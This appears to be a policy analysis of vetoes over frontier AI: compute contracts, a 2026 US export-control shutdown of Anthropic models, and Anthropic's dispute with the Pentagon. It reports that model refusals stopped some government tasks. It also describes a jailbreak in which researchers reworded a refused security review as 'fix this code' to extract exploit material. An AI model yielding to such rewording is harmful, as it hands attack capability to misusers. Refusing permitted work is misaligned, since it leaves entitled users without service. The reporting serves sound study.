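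Anthropic depends on SpaceX in a different way. The $9.3 billion exceeds the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter, and 90 days is little time to replace so much capacity. SpaceX reported in its prospectus that the first part of Colossus II took 91 days to bring into operation, and that a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site usually takes about two years. To replace the lost machines in time, Anthropic would have to rent existing ones, which others also want.

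Which company can hold up the other therefore depends on the market when the initial periods end. Suppose SpaceX's next-best customer would pay $2.5 billion a month for the same capacity. SpaceX has already built the data centres, so Anthropic could press for a price close to $2.5 billion, much as the publisher could underpay the press owner. If other developers were offering $4 billion, SpaceX could demand about that much from Anthropic. Finding a new tenant also takes time, and two idle months would lose SpaceX $6.2 billion in payments, which gives Anthropic some protection even when chips are scarce.

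In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the SpaceX deal would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back. On 18 November he said that Anthropic was extremely likely to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Anthropic has not announced such an order. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a supplier can strengthen its bargaining position by saying it has other uses for its machines, whether or not that is true.

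The October terms reduced the risk of hold-up but did not remove it. During the initial periods, Anthropic can adapt its work to the new capacity without fear that SpaceX will end the deal and renegotiate the price. After March 2027, each company is committed for only about three months at a time, so the term running to 2029 gives much less protection than it appears to.

### Musk's right to reclaim the machines

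Soon after the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes the post and presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) notes that the formal press release did not include the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

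SpaceX's June prospectus describes the agreements' terms on price, duration, notice and ownership of Anthropic's models, but does not include such a condition. The agreements may still contain one, because a summary can leave out terms and SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the agreements themselves. The public evidence for the right is Musk's post.

The condition would add most to SpaceX's power during the initial periods, when neither side can cancel, or if it let SpaceX take the machines back without 90 days' notice. After those periods, SpaceX can cancel by giving notice, without accusing Anthropic of anything. Musk's judgement matters in either case, since SpaceX expected him to hold about 82 per cent of shareholder votes after the June share sale.

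In July Musk said that he would not use the compute to harm a competitor and pointed out that SpaceX launches rivals' satellites on fair terms, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026). That record is relevant, but his statement does not bind SpaceX. Roytburg quotes the investor Gene Munster, who in May gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years and thought Musk's habit of changing his mind mattered more than the exact provision.

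### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft had a stronger position with OpenAI because its contract restricted where OpenAI could get compute. In January 2023, Microsoft described its cloud, Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive provider. This exclusivity let Microsoft veto OpenAI's use of any other cloud company. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had replaced exclusivity for new capacity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. If Microsoft declined to supply new capacity, it could no longer prevent others from supplying it.

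Later that year OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It needed an agreement with Microsoft over the existing rights. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their revised terms on 28 October.

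| Subject | Before the October 2025 revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI could choose any supplier, and committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
| OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models | Only on Azure, until 2030 | Only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers |
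| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decided | An independent expert panel had to verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2030, excluding AGI | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had reached AGI. The revision removed a veto on each side, as Microsoft gave up its hold over new compute and OpenAI gave up its sole power to declare AGI. Microsoft also received about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion.

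Microsoft and OpenAI had also tried to share a veto over safety through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft said in 2023 reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. Although the board had the right to refuse, Microsoft could bypass it because it already had the model and the computers to run it.

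### Enforcing a safety agreement or breaking one

Suppose developer A, in the five-party example, breaks a promise to keep a dangerous model offline until testing body T has examined it. Cloud provider C could enforce the promise by suspending A's machines. This would work best if A ran the model only on C's cloud and C could tell that A was running it. But A might move the model to another cloud, and a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses more easily than it can tell what the computing is for.

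A single supplier can be enough to disrupt an agreement, but enforcing one may require several suppliers to refuse together. If a developer divides its work equally among four cloud providers, one provider's refusal removes only a quarter of the developer's computing capacity. But if a tester runs its tests on that provider's machines, the provider can stop them alone. A developer that loses capacity also chooses what to cut, and it may cut safety research to keep serving paying customers.

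Whether C would use its power well depends on its other relationships with A. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier that competes with A may be too willing to find that A has breached the agreement, because it gains customers when A's service stops.

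An investor has the opposite incentive. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained* (2026). Amazon has no voting shares or board seat, so its power over Anthropic comes from its funding and computing power. If it suspended Anthropic's access to computing power for a breach, it would risk losing a major customer and reducing the value of its own investment. Since a company can be both rival and investor, it is hard to predict which motive would prevail. C's decision would be easier to trust if T decided whether A had broken the agreement.

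Long contracts protect a developer from some of these threats but can make restraint more expensive. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity they deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Amazon agreement runs to April 2036, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity.

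If a safety agreement required a pause in some of Anthropic's work, Anthropic would have to find another use for the machines or pay for them to sit idle. A pause that delayed new capacity could also delay Amazon's financing. The SpaceX contracts are more flexible, since Anthropic could leave them on 90 days' notice from 2027, but the same clause allows SpaceX to take back the machines.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. The programme's largest potential sources of finance include the chip designer Broadcom with $42 billion, Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion. The programme would make it harder for a cloud company to switch off Anthropic's machines, but its rivals Google and Amazon could still refuse to finance new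 ones.

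## Governments that can stop a model's release or sharing

An AI developer can eventually replace a cloud provider, but not the government whose laws it has to obey. In 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos models twice, through an informal objection in April and a legal order in June. In July members of Congress proposed a law to govern such orders.

### The April objection

On 7 April Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers found the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that it began with 12 American technology and financial firms. Anthropic then added some 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

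Anthropic next proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. White House officials objected over security, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model. More computing power would have addressed only the second concern.

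The objection had no legal force of its own. Nobody needed a licence to give a customer access to Mythos in April, and the *Journal* report mentions no order or statute. Anthropic still had reasons to wait, because it was trying to repair relations with the administration after a dispute with the Pentagon, and officials could use stronger powers if it ignored them.

The objection only delayed the expansion. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The *Washington Post* reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports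 named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

The additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before the next models came out. An informal veto works only while the developer would rather comply than risk a harsher measure, and by June the government was ready to use one.

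### From a partial ban to a total one

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and that officials had not objected.

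Three days later, at 1 p.m. in Washington, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

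The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models. But export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, and it couldn't check each user's nationality. Many people also used the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this problem for businesses with foreign staff.

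An imperfect check would have been legally dangerous at this scale. If 100 million foreigners had been using Fable 5, a check that caught 99 per cent of them would still have let a million through.

The shutdown of Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic knew which organisations had it. But each organisation would have had to screen its own employees, and the order took effect at once. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have managed a partial ban on Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose.

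### What Amazon's researchers found

News reports traced the order to Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

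Anthropic confirmed part of this on 30 June, when it wrote that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic did not mention Jassy's call. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not share the details.

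Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny the call when a House committee questioned him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The role of the researchers' report is therefore well established, but the evidence that the call was important comes from unnamed sources. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials, so the government may have acted on several warnings.

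The bypass was simple. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, wrote that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security problems. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it produced repairs, which they turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

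Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, quotes Moussouris as saying that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

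### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the level set by Mythos, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration.

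Anthropic responded with tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of those flaws. These results suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder an attacker who knew the technique.

But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Officials could reasonably worry that a different bypass would expose abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic itself had said on 12 June that somebody would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding one, and that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

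The dispute was therefore partly about how much risk is acceptable and partly about who should decide. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated this call on the night of the shutdown and added that decisions should rest on technical facts.

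### The terms of the reopening

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Approving organisations instead of individuals removed the need to check anyone's nationality.

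On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in his letter:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

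Anthropic went further in its announcement than in the letter, offering government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Some officials had worried in April about the government's share of Anthropic's computing power, but there is no evidence that they imposed the June order to get more of it.

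The June order also made informal requests more powerful. Two weeks later, for example, OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 in response to a request alone. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. A separate executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But when Fable 5 came back, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

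Anthropic did not restore Mythos 5 to everyone after the legal barrier was removed. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners. In practice, it was again seeking the kind of informal consent it had sought in April.

### Defenders and allies

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The second argument weakens the first, because if other models could do the same work, defenders lost less by switching to them.

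The argument that withdrawal hurt defenders is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5, so withdrawing it inconvenienced attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to partners it had selected for defensive work, so withdrawing it mainly hurt those partners. It would also have hindered attackers if a partner had misused its access or let someone else in, which is presumably why the growing list of partners worried officials.

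Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios, so the order mainly added restrictions on friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. Some Indian government agencies and companies had only recently received access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), as had NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. After 26 June, foreign employees of listed American companies could use Mythos 5 again, but these partners still had to wait.

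The G7 leaders met at Évian in France five days after the order. Trump and Amodei both attended a discussion between government and business leaders, where Amodei reportedly urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Trusted-partner access posed a problem for allies because the United States decided who was trusted and could reverse that decision within hours. A promise of notice before any withdrawal would have helped them, but the United States would have had to accept a limit on its veto.

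Allied countries could instead fund a frontier developer together, sharing a cost that few of them could bear alone. The developer would operate under their laws, so the United States could not cut off its models by writing to an American company. Having a substitute would also strengthen the allies' position in negotiations for access to American models.

Such a developer would take years to build, and it would still be partly under American control because it would probably need American-designed chips and the export licences that go with them. Its owners could also block one another. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly build the Eurofighter Typhoon, and Germany spent years blocking a British plan to sell more of them to Saudi Arabia before dropping its objection in January 2024. The governments behind a joint AI developer would need to agree at the start whether any one of them could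 block a model's export.

### The export-control route

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies selling to China, but never to control access to an AI model. He cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

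It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights. Kessler's own bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

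The department could reply that foreigners can train a rival model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology, although that would not obviously justify banning all foreign use.

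A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

A company has 45 days to appeal within the department by writing to the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the bureau's *Part 756*, the under secretary can refuse a hearing, and his decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Anthropic would have been asking Kessler, the under secretary, to overturn an order that his superior had signed. Courts offer limited help because the 2018 export-control statute exempts these decisions from ordinary administrative review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

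Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Kessler said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models, but the government has not published an assessment supporting the order.

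### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the commerce secretary an explicit power to suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving help beyond what is publicly available with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

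The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, renewable only with new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed independent assessors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The government would then depend less on a warning from a company that both invests in the developer and competes with it.

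| | Informal objection | Export-control letter | Order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | White House officials | The Commerce Department, without other departments' agreement | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| On what evidence | Whatever officials find persuasive | A judgement about national security or military-intelligence use, with no published assessment | A preliminary judgement at first, then written findings of imminent catastrophic risk |
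| How long it lasts | As long as the developer complies | Until the department withdraws it | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| How to appeal | Negotiate, or go ahead and risk a formal order | Write to the under secretary, or bring a limited court challenge | Ask for a hearing, then challenge a final order in federal court |

The hearing would be an improvement for developers, because the secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. But the secretary would appoint the hearing officer or decide the case personally. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide.

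Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill the episode could have ended before a judge considered whether the government had enough evidence. The customer who sued in June filed a complaint within 11 days. The bill thus gives developers more protection inside the department but could delay independent review. However, it stops the secretary from repeating a provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

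The June order might have failed the bill's test. The flaws in Amazon's report seem far from causing $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic could have argued that equivalent help was already publicly available. That argument might not have succeeded, because one of the bill's exclusions covers publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Showing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer would not be enough to qualify.

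The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out improvised orders and many informal demands, but it might still allow some export controls. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger of military-intelligence use, and a future secretary could claim that an export control on the same ground had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

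The power would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, the government would have only export controls and informal pressure to use against them.

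## Companies that refuse military and government uses

In the disputes over Mythos, Anthropic needed the US government's consent, but earlier in 2026 the government needed Anthropic's. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

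### Three ways to limit a customer

A supplier can forbid a use in its contract, build safeguards into the model or service, or withdraw the service. How well each works depends on whether the customer has its own copy of the model or sends requests to machines the supplier runs.

| Method | Customer has its own copy | Supplier runs the service |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Still binding, but the supplier may never learn of a breach | Still binding, and the supplier has a better chance of noticing a breach |
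| Refusals trained into the model | Keep working, but the supplier cannot change them | The supplier can change them by replacing the model |
| Filters that screen requests | Work only if the customer leaves them on | The supplier can tighten them at any time |
| Withdrawal of service | Ends only support and future models | Stops the use immediately |

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. Once the model was in place, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic could therefore refuse permission for the uses its contract prohibited, but it could not withhold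 access until the Pentagon wanted a new model.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

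That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A more reliable model might resolve the first objection, but resolving the second would require a new law or a promise that Anthropic could enforce. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

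Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

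On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either prohibited use, so the dispute was largely about who would set the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

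The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside its military work. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close".

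### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, under one of the laws, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing the military's AI supply during a war.

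Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. She held that it was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and said only that it could not trust the company. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules by letting Michael write the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

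On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The law did not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

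The majority's concern makes most sense for future models, since Claude Gov could not change after delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model, but its tests might miss a refusal that appeared only in rare combat situations. Lin had replied to a similar argument that many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. Unlike those suppliers, Anthropic had said which uses it wanted to prevent. That gave it a motive to train a model to refuse them, but is weak evidence that it would do so secretly.

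The past refusals are also weak evidence. Lin discussed one from 2025, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority's reading could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers for not paying.

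Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a clean break to a slow review of each system. This has some force, because cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from the products contractors had built it into. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered those rules.

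The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the two laws' different wording doesn't explain that disagreement as it does the one over what counts as a supply-chain risk. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism. She relied partly on a memo in which Michael cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Katsas ruled that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, and the majority noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through the company's years of advocacy on AI safety.

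Hegseth's actions give some support to each view. His ultimatum made the designation depend on the contract clause, which fits the majority's account. He also banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which is easier to explain as punishment, and the government conceded that no law authorised the ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not yet decided. The California injunction is permanent, but the surviving designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and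 from the work contractors do for it.

Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the appeals court noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A supplier with fewer private customers might not have been able to afford to refuse.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The company published an account of the agreement on 28 February, with extracts from the contract, and added a clause on surveillance in early March. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions.

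| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI said it had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed | All lawful purposes allowed |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
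| Control of the model in use | None after delivery | OpenAI runs it in the cloud with its own safeguards |

The main difference on weapons is that OpenAI's limit depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Outsiders cannot fully check this because OpenAI published only extracts of the contract. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

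OpenAI's terms gave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's, but OpenAI kept more practical control. It could change its filters or cut off access during an operation, which Anthropic could not do to Claude Gov. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would interfere during a war, OpenAI's arrangement offered less technical protection than Anthropic's. The Pentagon apparently cared more about whether a supplier was willing to refuse than whether it was able to.

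OpenAI's agreement also weakened Anthropic's veto by giving the Pentagon a substitute. Sahoo and colleagues model this problem as one in which an institution gains more from accepting military work when its competitors hold back. With the values they chose, each institution settles at 15 per cent of full restraint. The figure has no empirical basis, but the incentive is plausible.

### Starlink near Crimea and Microsoft in Israel

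Ukraine's armed forces have relied heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukrainian drone boats carrying explosives lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea, and washed ashore. In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to turn it on because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then accepted that account.

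The attack failed in both accounts, but Isaacson's original version is the only one in which SpaceX withdrew a service that Ukraine was relying on. Ukraine had apparently planned the attack without knowing where coverage ended. Musk also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without government approval. If so, Washington could also have blocked its use there by refusing permission.

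Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown of working coverage over parts of Ukraine, including some of the Kherson region, during a counter-offensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is right, SpaceX withdrew service that troops were already using.

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, though it continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. In August, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence for parts of the report.

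Microsoft could stop the service because it ran the machines, but it acted only after journalists had exposed how the service was being used. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article, so Microsoft's withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance.

### Who should set the limits

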